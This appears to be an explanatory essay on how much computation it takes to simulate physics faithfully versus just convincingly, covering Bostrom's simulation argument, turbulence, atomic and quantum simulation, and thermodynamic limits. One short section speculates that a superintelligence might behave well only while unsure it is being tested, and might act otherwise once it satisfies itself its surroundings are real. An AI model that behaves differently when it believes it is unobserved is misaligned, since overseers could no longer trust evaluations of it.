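# The cost of simulating physical reality, and whether a cheap simulation can fool a reasoning agent

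## What it means to simulate reality well enough

A computer simulation of a physical system is a program that stores a description of the system and updates it step by step using fixed rules. Engineers simulate bridges, and astronomers simulate galaxies. Philosophers and physicists also argue over whether somebody could simulate a whole world, including its inhabitants, without the inhabitants finding out. That argument mixes two questions: how much computation it takes to reproduce physics at a given level of detail, and how much it takes just to keep an observer inside the simulation from noticing anything wrong. The second amount may be far smaller, and how much smaller depends on the observer.

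Suppose a materials scientist living inside such a simulation puts a flake of silicon into an electron microscope, and a picture must appear on the screen. The simulators, who built and run the simulation, use a host computer that obeys the physics of their own world. What must that computer calculate to produce the picture?

The host could compute what happens in the flake, from the vibration of the atoms to the scattering of the electron beam, and produce the picture from that. Real microscopists already do part of this. Their most popular method, multislice simulation, sends a mathematical electron wave through a model of the specimen and alters the wave a little at each stage, as *Deep Learning in Electron Microscopy* (2020) describes. The method is accurate but slow. Alternatively, the host could produce any picture that the scientist will accept, and microscopists have a version of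 this too. *Exploring Generative Adversarial Networks for Image-to-Image Translation in STEM Simulation* (2020) describes two neural networks trained against each other. One turns a quick, crude simulated image into an estimate of the multislice image. The other is trained to distinguish these estimates from true multislice images, which pushes the first network to make its estimates more "believable". *FakET* (2023) applies neural style transfer, which redraws one image in the manner of another, to a related kind of microscopy where the physics-based programs need a lot of computation. A trained model that imitates the output of a more computationally demanding simulation is called a learned emulator. Somebody usually has to run the demanding simulation first to produce the training examples.

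A faithful simulation computes the physics everywhere, down to a stated scale, whether or not anyone is observing. An appearance-only simulation computes only enough to keep the observers inside it from noticing anything wrong.

In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from his 2022 book *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers draws related distinctions. A perfect simulation follows all the laws of physics, while an imperfect one allows approximations and exceptions. A global simulation covers a whole universe in detail, while a local one covers only part of it, such as New York. Local simulations need less computation, but they have edges. In the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, the simulators built only Southern California, and a man who drives towards Nevada meets "Road closed" signs and then mountains that dissolve into thin green lines. Chalmers suggests adding detail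 as the observers reach further. For example, the far side of the moon would need revision once spacecraft could photograph it. On-demand detail is detail that the host generates only when an observer is about to look, and most appearance-only proposals rely on it heavily.

### How far a good picture gets you

Davydiuk, Krieg and colleagues warned in *The rising danger of AI-generated images in nanomaterials science* (2025) that AI tools can now make convincing images of nanomaterials, including nonexistent ones such as "nano-cheetos". The nanomaterial fakes took under an hour to make, without simulating any atoms. The team asked 250 scientists to tell real images from generated ones. Experts were right 40–51% of the time, according to *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026), which is about what guessing would give. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter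 Scientific Outcomes* (2026), 24 PhD-level reviewers averaged 50.5% on laboratory blots and tumour photographs.

But those scientists had only the pictures. Chemistry World reports that the nanomaterials team wants journals to require the instrument's raw files, which are much harder to fake, and that one team member also recommends replication studies. The simulated scientist can use both checks, and she can also tilt the flake, heat it, or cut it in two and send half to a colleague with a different instrument. Every later measurement has to agree with the first picture. A host that drew the picture without computing any atoms must then invent atoms that fit it and keep track of what it has shown each observer.

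Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) argues that the view through an electron microscope has to look unsuspicious, but that the viewer usually has "no way of confirming its coherence with unobserved parts of the microscopic world". Bostrom makes an exception for devices that people build to exploit unseen microscopic processes for results they can check independently. The standard example is a computer. The host may therefore have to represent the scientist's own computer continuously, down to its individual logic elements, even if it fills in the details of the silicon later.

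### Fidelity, and the units of cost

*Fidelity and Validity* (Hughes and Rolek, 2003) adopts a working group's definition of fidelity as how closely a simulation matches what a real thing is and does, or how closely it matches "the perception" of that thing. The definition combines two questions that need separate treatment here. The paper separates fidelity from validity, which it uses to mean fitness for a particular purpose. A crude model can be valid if the missing detail has no effect on what the user wants to know. A simulation that reproduces only appearances is meant to go unnoticed, so its validity depends on nobody noticing the missing detail.

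Here fidelity means only how closely a simulation matches the real process. Specifying it requires four quantities: the smallest length the program resolves, the time step between updates, the region covered and the error tolerated. In silicon, the atoms sit roughly a quarter of a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart. They vibrate around 10¹³ times a second, so a program that follows them needs steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. The region might be the flake, the laboratory or the Earth. Slightly misplacing each atom hardly changes the picture, but predicting where every atom will be a minute later demands far more precision, because small errors in the motion grow. The computation required depends on all four quantities, so any claim that a simulation is feasible or infeasible needs to specify them.

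Two units measure the resources a simulation needs. The first is the bit, a single yes-or-no digit, which measures storage. A grey picture of 1,000 by 1,000 dots, with 256 possible shades, takes 8 bits per dot, or 8 million bits in total. A flake of 100 by 100 by 20 nanometres holds about 10 million atoms. Storing three coordinates per atom, at 32 bits each, takes nearly a billion bits, about 120 times as much as the picture. That total leaves out the atoms' velocities and all their electrons.

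An operation is an elementary calculation, such as adding two numbers, and a computer's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. The fastest machine on the June 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers (TOP500, 2026) was LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If updating one atom takes 1,000 operations, a round number chosen for illustration, then simulating one second of the flake takes 10 million atoms × 1,000 operations × 10¹⁵ time steps, or 10²⁵ operations. LineShine would take more than seven weeks to perform them.

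These figures use powers of ten, so 10¹⁸ is a 1 followed by 18 zeros. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten, which makes the gaps between figures easy to underestimate. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Franco Vazza, 2025) estimates the information needed to simulate the Earth at two resolutions. If the smallest length simulated is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³³ centimetres, at which physicists expect their present theories to fail, the simulation needs 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits. If the smallest length is 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ centimetres, it needs 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits. Changing only the smallest length, one of the four parts of fidelity, reduces the requirement by a factor of about 6 × 10²³.

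How fast the work grows with the size of a problem, *n*, can matter more than the starting figure. Under polynomial growth, the work rises as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Under exponential growth, it rises as a fixed number raised to the power *n*, such as 2ⁿ. At *n* = 10, these come to 1,000 and 1,024 operations. At *n* = 100, the polynomial job takes a million operations, which LineShine would finish in less than a trillionth of a second. The exponential job takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ operations, which would keep LineShine running for about 18,000 years. Raising *n* to 101 adds 3% to the polynomial job but doubles the exponential one. For the exponential job, a computer a thousand times faster could handle an *n* only about ten larger.

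### Bostrom's argument and the quarrel over its price

Much of the interest in these costs comes from Bostrom's simulation argument, which is often mistaken for a claim that we live in a simulation. Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three propositions is true. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to technological maturity; or almost none of the mature ones want to run many simulations of people like their ancestors; or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. The reasoning is short. Let *x* be the average number of such simulations per human-level civilisation, counting the civilisations that run none. If each simulation holds about as many people as one original history, the simulated share of all people is

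*x* / (*x* + 1).

Bostrom breaks *x* into the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, the fraction of those that are interested in running simulations, and the number of simulations each interested one runs. If one in a thousand matures, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations, then *x* is 1,000 and the simulated share is 99.9%. When the number of simulations is enormous, *x* can stay small only if one of the two fractions is close to zero. The argument also assumes that a suitable program would be conscious, and that people with no evidence either way should set their confidence that they are simulated equal to the simulated share. This section leaves those assumptions to philosophers of mind and probability and examines the premise about computation. The number of simulations can be enormous only if each one takes little computation,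 and Bostrom's estimate of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for the whole mental history of humankind assumes that simulating the surroundings adds little to the computation needed for the brains. If only a faithful simulation would do, and no civilisation had the computing power to run one, all three propositions could be false.

Vazza concluded that no universe with our physics could simulate even the coarser of those two Earths at a useful speed. Bostrom (2025) replied in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that critiques which assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point"; he had already written in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was infeasible without radically new physics. Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown (2026) made the same objection in a commentary in the journal that published Vazza's paper. Their accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong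 Simulation Hypothesis*, traces the pattern through earlier critics. Michio Kaku cited a figure of 10²⁵ for modelling just the atoms in a goldfish bowl, and Sabine Hossenfelder pointed out that climate models cannot resolve weather below about 10 kilometres. In each case, the critic judges a simulation that only has to look real by the resources a faithful one would need.

The other side can make the same mistake. Bostrom mentions that simulators might want to investigate how civilisations develop when nobody is simulating them. Simulators with that aim want accurate results, and they couldn't learn what the silicon would have done from a host that makes up believable micrographs. They could still leave out detail that doesn't affect the history, but they would have to know which detail that is.

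Vazza (2026) stood by the paper on social media, saying that it tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test. In the paper, Vazza grants that physics sets no obvious limit on simulating a single brain that hallucinates everything else, a modern relative of Descartes's deceiving demon. But a shared and consistent experience for many people needs a consistent model of the world, and Vazza thinks this quickly escalates into a model of the Earth at very small scales once anyone does physics experiments. Edge and Brown object that this is an assertion, because observers need consistency only when they make an inquiry. Their objection seems right as far as it goes, but their own view, that a simulation would almost certainly need far fewer resources than Vazza's figures, is also an inference. The two sides disagree about the resources needed to keep many answers consistent for observers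 who look for contradictions.

### What decides whether an observer notices

According to *Heads or Tails* (2025), a simulation succeeds when the observer and the simulator together have properties that make a likeness appear to that observer. The same micrograph may satisfy a tired student but not a specialist, so any standard for "good enough" must specify the observer.

The observer's computing power matters mainly relative to the host's. Chalmers distinguishes pure sims, whose minds run inside the simulation, from biosims, whose bodies are outside the simulation but who receive their sensations from it. The host must perform every calculation that a pure sim makes, so a pure sim can never out-compute it. A mind on separate hardware has its own computing power, which could in principle exceed the host's. Both kinds are bounded observers, able to do only a limited amount of computation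 on what they see. Time also matters, because an observer with years to investigate can store old measurements and check new ones against them.

The better the observers' instruments, the more detail a simulation must reproduce or fake. In the biomedical study, the best commercial detector scored 0.79 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1, so software caught some of what the reviewers missed. Earthquake waves reveal features of the Earth's deep interior only down to about 100 kilometres, so a simulation could leave out anything smaller if observers had no other way to probe it. But neutrinos, particles that pass straight through the Earth, reach detectors on the far side, and this led Vazza to require much finer detail, with a smallest length of 10⁻²¹ centimetres. A defender of appearance-only simulation would answer that the host need only fake the detector's readings,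 but those readings would still have to convince people who know how neutrinos should behave.

Whether a simulation is good enough also depends on what the observer knows about the real world. Bostrom observes in the FAQ that a dreamer usually accepts the dream despite having been awake before. A simulated person may never have experienced anything except the simulation, and in that case can look only for internal contradictions. An observer with accurate records of the real world can also compare the simulation with those records.

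Finally, the simulators may be able to read or alter the observer's mind. Bostrom supposes that they could track the beliefs in every brain, predict when someone was about to make an observation, and fill in the detail in time. If this failed, they could edit the memory of whoever noticed, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation. This power changes the problem more than any of the others, because an observer can't rely on any test if the simulators can delete its suspicions. But they must be able to recognise a suspicion when it forms, which requires understanding the observer's mind as well as storing it.

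### Why forecasts of superintelligence depend on this

Bostrom writes in the FAQ that simulation-related considerations may affect what a machine superintelligence chooses to do. Predicting its behavior therefore requires predicting what it would believe about its surroundings. One possible prediction is that it will behave well because it can never rule out that it is in a test. This depends on appearance-only simulation continuing to work against an observer much more capable than any human scientist. Another is that it will soon satisfy itself that its surroundings are real and act accordingly, which depends on there being a test that no plausible simulators would have the resources to fake.

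Who the simulators are makes a large difference. If they are human engineers with a data centre, their budget is limited, and the system may know a good deal about it from its training. If they are beings in another world, the system can only guess at their physics, because everything it has learned about physics comes from inside the simulation. Vazza's energy figures apply to a host in a universe like ours, and Vazza grants that they might not apply in universes with very different physical properties. A superintelligence could therefore accept every figure in the paper and still be unsure whether the silicon under its microscope was simulated down to the atoms.

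## How the cost of simulating physics grows with detail

A program can simulate a glass of water by treating it as a continuous fluid divided into cells, by following each atom separately, or by calculating the joint quantum state of all the particles. These methods differ in how much detail they include and in how fast the computation grows as more detail is added.

### Grids

Simulations of air, water and heat usually divide space into a three-dimensional grid and store a few numbers for each cell, such as pressure, temperature and velocity. At each time step, the program updates every cell using the values in neighbouring cells. Halving the grid spacing splits each cell into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 smaller ones. The time step normally has to be halved too, because each update carries an influence only from a cell to its neighbours, so it can't correctly handle a gust that crosses several cells in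 one step. Eight times as many cells and twice as many steps make 16 times the work. In general, making the spacing finer by a factor *r* multiplies the work by *r*³ × *r*, or *r*⁴.

*Exascale-ready HemeLB for large-eddy simulation of full-human arterial blood flow* (2026) applies this rule to a working program. With points 0.1 millimetres apart, a simulation of the whole human arterial tree has 295 million fluid sites. With points 0.02 millimetres apart, it has 37 billion, about 125 times as many. The finer simulation also needs five times as many time steps, so each simulated second takes about 625 times as much computation.

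Shrinking the cells in a weather simulation from 10 kilometres wide to 1 metre wide makes the spacing 10,000 times finer and multiplies the work by 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶. A forecast that took one hour at the coarse spacing would take more than a trillion years on the same computer. This assumes that the height of the cells shrinks by the same factor as the width, and that the time step shrinks only in proportion to the spacing. For heat that spreads by diffusion, the simplest methods need a time step that shrinks with the square of the spacing, so each halving of the spacing multiplies the work by 32.

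The lowest 10 kilometres of the atmosphere contain about 5 × 10¹⁸ one-metre cells. If updating a cell once takes 1,000 operations, and the program updates every cell 340 times per simulated second to track sound waves, the supercomputer LineShine would take about nine days to simulate one second.

Modellers avoid most of this work by replacing whatever happens inside a cell with an approximate formula. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports Sabine Hossenfelder's objection that this is hard to do. Weather is nonlinear, so small disturbances spread to large scales, and the formula has to account for them correctly. Hossenfelder argues that climate scientists get it about right only because they can check it against observations. That seems a serious problem for simulators inventing a world from nothing. Simulators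 whose own world has weather, or who can complete one fine-grained run as a reference, would also have something to check against.

### Turbulence

In a turbulent fluid, large eddies break up into smaller ones until the eddies are so small that friction within the fluid turns their motion into heat. A simulation that computes the flow without approximate formulas must resolve the smallest eddies. How small they are depends on the Reynolds number,

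Re = *UL*/*ν*,

where *U* is the typical speed of the flow, *L* is the size of the largest eddies and *ν* is the viscosity divided by the density. Honey creeping off a spoon has a low Reynolds number, and wind has a very high one.

A large eddy of size *L* and speed *U* carries energy of about *U*² per kilogram of fluid and breaks up in a time of about *L*/*U*, so energy passes down to smaller eddies at a rate *ε* of about *U*³/*L*. The size *η* at which friction dissipates the eddies should depend only on *ε* and *ν*, and their only combination with units of length is (*ν*³/*ε*)^(1/4). Substituting for *ε* gives *L*/*η* = Re^(3/4). A grid that spans the largest eddy and resolves the smallest needs that many cells in each of three directions, or Re^(9/4) in total. The time step can be no longer than about *η*/*U*, so following the flow for the lifetime of one large eddy takes another Re^(3/4)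 steps. The total work therefore grows roughly as Re³, so doubling the speed of the flow takes eight times the work.

*Detailed assessment of calculating drag force with quantum computers* (2024) gives the same cube rule and puts the practical limit of current supercomputers at a Reynolds number of about 10⁴, roughly that of a briskly stirred cup of coffee. Specialists can go somewhat further in simple geometries such as a channel, where *Full Turbulence Simulation of Channel Flow at Re_τ ≈ 1000* (2026) resolves the smallest eddies in every direction. Its Reynolds number of 1,000 is based on a slower reference speed and corresponds to a few tens of thousands on the scale used here. But a 10-metre-per-second wind in a layer of air a kilometre deep has a Reynolds number of nearly 10⁹. By the cube rule, simulating it would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ times as much computation as the coffee. Its smallest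 eddies are less than a millimetre across, so even the one-metre weather grid would miss them. *Large/small eddy simulations* (2024) concludes that this scaling puts first-principles modelling of realistic systems beyond modern computers.

The Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds, so no fixed grid, however fine, can follow every flow they allow. OpenAI proved that speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge then proved it with no outside force, in work that the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Real water never reaches infinite speed, because it consists of molecules and the equations stop describing it at the scale of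 molecules.

Simulators who want only realistic turbulence can do much better than the cube. *Predicting any small-scale statistics of high-Reynolds-number turbulence using ensemble simulations* (2025) replaces one huge simulation with many small ones, each representing conditions that occur somewhere in the large flow. Most of the volume of a huge simulation repeats average conditions far more often than anyone needs for good statistics, and the small runs can stop as soon as their statistics settle. The estimated saving is

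(1/*n*) × (*R*_large/*R*_small)⁵,

where *n* is the number of small runs and *R* is a version of the Reynolds number based on smaller eddies. If the large flow has ten times the *R* of the small ones, and the simulators use 100 small runs, the method takes a thousandth of the work. It reproduces how often gusts of each strength occur. It can't predict which gust will take off a particular hat.

### A glass of water, atom by atom

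Molecular dynamics is the standard way to simulate matter as atoms. The program calculates the force that the surrounding atoms exert on each atom, moves every atom a tiny distance, and repeats. The total below is a rough estimate made for this report and isn't based on a published figure, so the inputs matter more than the answer.

A quarter of a litre of water contains about 8.4 × 10²⁴ molecules, which makes 2.5 × 10²⁵ atoms. As with the silicon flake, the program needs about 10¹⁵ steps per simulated second. Each atom has several hundred neighbours within a nanometre, and the force from each of them takes some tens of operations to work out, with one calculation serving both atoms in a pair. That suggests 10³ to 10⁴ operations per atom per step. Multiplying the three,

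2.5 × 10²⁵ atoms × 10¹⁵ steps × (10³ to 10⁴) operations

comes to between 10⁴³ and 10⁴⁴ operations for one simulated second, in round numbers. At the lower end, LineShine would take about 26 million times the present age of the universe. Even a planet-sized host computer performing 10⁴² operations per second would run the glass 25 to 250 times slower than real time.

The same glass takes very little computation to simulate as a fluid. Cells a tenth of a millimetre wide are about fine enough to capture the eddies of ordinary stirring, and the glass holds 250 million of them. At 1,000 steps per simulated second and 1,000 operations per cell per step, one simulated second takes 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, which LineShine performs in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Simulating the atoms instead multiplies the work by at least 10²⁹, but somebody who only stirs the water and watches would see no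 difference. A biochemist studying how a protein dissolved in the water folds would need something closer to the atomic simulation.

Once a program follows atoms, the work grows only in proportion to the number of atoms and the simulated time. But the Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the same assumptions give 10⁶⁸ to 10⁶⁹ operations for one second of the planet.

This estimate is also too low because it uses fixed formulas for the forces. The forces come from the electrons, and simple formulas fail when electrons rearrange themselves, as they do in most chemical reactions. Chemists often calculate the electrons with density functional theory, an approximation that works from the overall density of electrons instead of their full joint state. In conventional programs, the computation this takes grows as the cube of the number of electrons, and calculating the full joint state takes far more.

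### Quantum systems on classical machines

Describing three coins on a table takes three entries, one for each coin, but three quantum particles with two states each, such as electrons whose spin can point up or down, need eight. Their joint state assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each combination from up-up-up to down-down-down. The amplitudes determine the probabilities of measurement results. Separate descriptions of each particle are generally not enough to reconstruct the joint state, and when they aren't, the particles are entangled. Each additional particle doubles the number of combinations, so *n* two-state particles need 2ⁿ amplitudes.

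A qubit is a two-state quantum system used for computing. In *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) store each amplitude in 16 bytes at full precision. Simulating 32 qubits then takes 64 gibibytes, which a well-equipped workstation can hold, and 50 qubits take about 18 petabytes, or 18 million billion bytes. JUPITER, the German supercomputer in the title, had only an eighth of that in usable memory. The team compressed each amplitude into 2 bytes, which in general loses some precision, and spread the list of amplitudes over 16,384 chips. Every operation on a qubit had to update the whole list.

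*NVIDIA Simulates 104-Qubit Fault-Tolerant Quantum Processor on JUPITER Supercomputer* (Rojas, 2026) dates the earlier record of 48 qubits to 2019. Better machines and programming raised the record by two qubits over six years. Among the programs that *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) compares, only the Jülich group's has gone beyond 42 qubits. At 300 qubits, the list would have 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, or about 20 billion for every atom in the observable universe.

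Many quantum states have a structure that allows a much shorter description. A tensor network replaces the full list with a chain or web of small tables, one for each particle. Links between the tables represent the entanglement, and stronger entanglement requires more values per link. For a chain of 50 particles with 100 values per link, each table holds 2 × 100 × 100 numbers, so the whole chain takes about a million numbers instead of 10¹⁵. In a strongly entangled state, though, the largest links may need 2²⁵ values, about 33 million, which makes the network no smaller than the full list.

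Programs written for one problem can handle much larger cases of it than universal programs can. When the Jülich program simulated a 48-qubit computer running the original version of Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring, the largest number it could factor was 65,531. De Raedt and colleagues report that a dedicated program for the same algorithm factored 549,755,813,701, but they warn that comparing the two kinds of program is "a delicate issue". The 104-qubit simulation that Rojas describes modelled one specific error-correction procedure. A full list for 104 qubits would take 3 × 10³² bytes, so the program can't have stored one.

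The number of particles sets the worst case, but the structure of an actual experiment may make it much easier to simulate, as another recent case shows. In July 2026, IBM announced that its 70-qubit processor had passed the point where classical computers could keep up. *古典電腦逆襲 效能追平並超越IBM 70量子位元實驗* (何, 2026) reports that a team including researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University then ran one of the test cases, with 64 qubits, on eight graphics processors in a comparable time. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match to the ideal output, the classical simulation scored at least 0.908 and IBM's hardware scored 0.349. IBM's error-detection scheme had pushed the T gates, the operations that make a circuit hard to simulate, towards the end, which made the whole circuit much easier to simulate.

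### Quantum systems on quantum machines

A quantum computer doesn't need the list, because its qubits can hold the same kind of joint state. It needs *n* qubits, plus some spares, to simulate *n* two-state particles. It applies the interactions between small groups of particles one after another in short time steps, which approximates all the interactions acting at once.

A quantum system's Hamiltonian, a mathematical expression for its energy, determines how the system changes. A Hamiltonian is "sparse" if each configuration of the system leads directly to only a few others, as when particles interact only with their near neighbours. *Limitations on the simulation of non-sparse Hamiltonians* (Childs and Kothari, 2009) states that a quantum computer can simulate a sparse Hamiltonian in a number of operations proportional to the simulated time, multiplied by the strength of the interactions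 and by a polynomial in the logarithm of the number of possible configurations. A system of *n* two-state particles has 2ⁿ configurations, and the logarithm of 2ⁿ is proportional to *n*, so this last factor grows polynomially with *n* rather than exponentially. The paper also proves that no general method for non-sparse Hamiltonians can keep the number of operations polynomial in the simulated time, the interaction strength and the logarithm of the number of configurations, even on a quantum computer.

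*Suzuki-Trotter Decompositions and other Methods for Quantum Time Evolution* (2026) notes that quantum algorithms for field theory, which describes elementary particles, are exponentially faster than the known classical ones. Quantum hardware is also improving. Starr (2026) reports in *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer* that an IBM machine took 19 seconds to finish a computation that could take a supercomputer a century, although the Shanghai result is a reason to treat such comparisons with care.

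The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* that, if current ideas about quantum gravity are right, about 10¹²² qubits suffice to describe the observable universe. A quantum computer with roughly that many qubits could simulate it. A classical computer could too, but would take about 2 to the power 10¹²² steps. Known particle physics is hard to simulate on any computer, as Aaronson explains in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, because some of its equations distinguish left-handed from right-handed particles, and placing them on a grid introduces an unwanted extra symmetry. Physicists have partial solutions, including simulating a theory with an additional dimension whose boundary behaves correctly.

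### The sign problem and the headlines of 2017

Physicists often simulate quantum systems on classical computers with quantum Monte Carlo, which estimates a system's properties by random sampling. The method rewrites the system as a huge collection of classical configurations, each with a weight, and samples them in proportion to their weights. This works only if the weights can serve as probabilities. Many systems have a sign problem, meaning that some weights are negative or complex, the contributions nearly cancel, and the number of samples needed to find the small remainder can grow exponentially.

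Sometimes a change of description makes all the weights positive. *On the computational complexity of curing non-stoquastic Hamiltonians* proves that finding such a change is NP-complete, even among changes that act on each particle separately, so probably no efficient method works for every case. In *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*, Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017) found a physical property that rules out any such change. It occurs in fractional quantum Hall systems, where particles confined to a thin layer in a strong magnetic field behave collectively. Some of these systems carry heat at right angles to a temperature difference, in fixed units. Physicists class this as a gravitational response because the mathematics resembles a response to curved or twisted space.

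Ringel and Kovrizhin argued by contradiction. If a fractional quantum Hall system had a description with local, non-negative weights, that description would use only real numbers, and every wave travelling one way along an edge of the material would have a counterpart travelling the other way along the same edge. But the waves at each edge of such a system travel in only one direction, so the description can't exist. Ringel and Kovrizhin did not address non-local ways of removing the signs. They studied bosons, which lack the sign changes that occur with electrons, to show that those changes are not the source of the obstruction.

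The paper's main text never mentions the simulation hypothesis, but Hays (2017) covered the paper for UPI under the headline *We're not living in a simulation, scientists confirm*. Popular Science's *Good news! We're probably not living in a computer simulation* presented as the discovery the fact that storing the information for a couple of hundred electrons would take more atoms than the universe has. That is the 2ⁿ rule, which physicists had known for decades. Ringel told the magazine that a phenomenon classical computers can't simulate would mean we are not in a simulation run on one, but added that the claim would not hold if the simulators had quantum computers.

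In *Because you asked*, Aaronson identified four gaps between the paper and the headlines, any one of which would be enough to defeat the headlines' claim. The result covers only local changes of description within one family of algorithms. Nobody has proved that classical computers can't efficiently simulate quantum ones, although most experts believe it. Even with such a proof, the simulators might be using a quantum computer. And if they had only a classical one, they could take a trillion years to compute each of our seconds, and we couldn't notice, because our clocks would slow down with everything else. The last two gaps seem to me the most damaging, because no improvement to the mathematics would close them.

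The task is even easier for an appearance-only simulation, because the sideways heat flow comes in fixed units that the simulators could look up. The host could then show the right number on the experimenter's screen without sampling anything.

### No shortcut through time

If a single planet orbits a star with nothing else nearby, a formula gives its position a million years from now with hardly more work than its position tomorrow. Most systems have no such formula, and nobody can find out what they will do much faster than by working through the steps. Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. For ordinary classical systems, the evidence for it is mostly the long failure to find shortcuts, while for quantum systems, theorems support it.

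Berry, Ahokas and colleagues proved the original no-fast-forwarding theorem in *Efficient quantum algorithms for simulating sparse Hamiltonians* by designing a physical system whose behaviour solves a problem already known to be hard. In this system, a particle moves along two parallel tracks of *N* segments, each with a hidden bit. If the bit is 0 the tracks run straight on, and if it is 1 they swap over. A particle that starts on the upper track ends there if the number of 1s is even, and on the lower track if it is odd. Mathematicians had already shown that even a quantum computer must look up at least *N*/2 of the bits to learn whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Simulating the particle's journey gives the answer, so it must take at least that many look-ups. The work therefore grows at least in proportion to the duration of the journey, once the strength of the interactions is fixed.

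The theorem applies to a general method that can only look up entries of the Hamiltonian, so particular systems may still have shortcuts. *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and exponentially precise measurements* (Atia and Aharonov, 2017) gives efficient shortcuts for two families, including particles that move without interacting with one another. It also shows that no shortcut works for every physically realistic system, even with a full description of the system, unless quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Almost nobody expects quantum computers to be able to do this.

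In *Sustained growth of quantum circuit complexity in many-body Hamiltonian dynamics* (2026), Lee, Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi proved, without the unproven assumption, that no polynomial-sized quantum circuit can take a typical system with local interactions directly to an arbitrary later time. If a system does have such a shortcut, a small random change to its interactions would remove it. *An Oracle-Free Quantum Algorithm for Nonadiabatic Quantum Molecular Dynamics* (2026) draws the corresponding conclusion for molecules whose electrons and nuclei move together, and calls their dynamics computationally irreducible.

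Extra processors let the host update more atoms at once, but the time steps must still run in order because each depends on the result of the one before. If a step takes a nanosecond, the 10¹⁵ steps in one second of the glass of water take over 11 days, however many processors the host has.

Lee and colleagues also found that as such a system settles to a uniform temperature, its full quantum state keeps getting more complicated for an exponentially long time, but the state of a small region inside it does not. Once the region has settled, preparing a state that matches it takes far less work than preparing the whole, and how it got there no longer matters. They suggest that nobody notices the growing complexity because a realistic observer measures only small regions. A host that had to reproduce a spoonful of lukewarm tea could therefore start from the tea's temperature, without simulating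 the history of the cup.

### Chaos and precision

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles in a time *T*, keeping it within bounds for a time *t* requires about *t*/*T* additional binary digits in the starting values.

For the molecules in a liquid, a doubling time of a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds) is a reasonable round figure. A program that stores positions as 32-bit numbers therefore loses the exact history of the glass within about 30 picoseconds. To follow that history for a full second, it would need about 10¹² extra bits for every coordinate and a method accurate enough to match at each step. Arithmetic on numbers that long would multiply the earlier total of 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ operations by ten billion or so. These figures apply to the classical model of water. In quantum mechanics, two nearly identical states stay equally close as they evolve, so errors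 add up instead of doubling, and the difficulty is the number of amplitudes.

Chemists who simulate liquids don't try to track one exact history. In a simulation of water, a rounding error changes which possible history the simulation follows, but not the pressure, the temperature or the rate at which milk would mix in. Similarly, climate models can't predict the weather on a particular day decades ahead, but they can estimate how often heatwaves will occur.

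The precision that simulators need therefore depends on their purpose. If they want to replay their own past exactly, they need starting values more precise than any measurement could supply. If they only need a past that could have happened, they can choose any reasonable starting point and accept the rounding errors, because the inhabitants have no copy of the exact history to compare with. But the errors must not break laws that the inhabitants can test. If rounding added a little energy at every step, the glass of water would slowly warm up on its own, and the inhabitants could detect this with a cheap thermometer.

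## What physical law allows a computer to do

Simulating one second of a glass of water atom by atom takes at least 10⁴³ operations. The host computer needs matter to store the numbers and energy to change them, and it has to get rid of the heat it produces. If the simulators' world has physics like ours, limits on heat, speed and memory apply to every machine they could build, however advanced.

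### Heat

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. But the microscopic laws of physics are one-to-one, so two different starting states always lead to two different later states. The difference between an old 0 and an old 1 must therefore survive somewhere. If it is no longer in the memory, it has gone into the random motion of nearby atoms, which now have twice as many states they could be in. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant *k* times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so the entropy of the surroundings rises by *k* ln 2. At temperature *T*, that means releasing heat of at least

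*kT* ln 2.

Landauer's limit, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased at room temperature. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) puts the heat from a modern transistor at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, some 35,000 times the limit. Even a machine operating at this limit at room temperature, erasing one bit per operation, would release 3 × 10²² joules for each simulated second of the glass of water, about as much energy as the whole Earth receives from sunlight in two days.

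A computer can compute without erasing information. An ordinary AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A Toffoli gate can compute AND without this loss. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can do any computation reversibly. It computes the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs backwards to clear its intermediate results.

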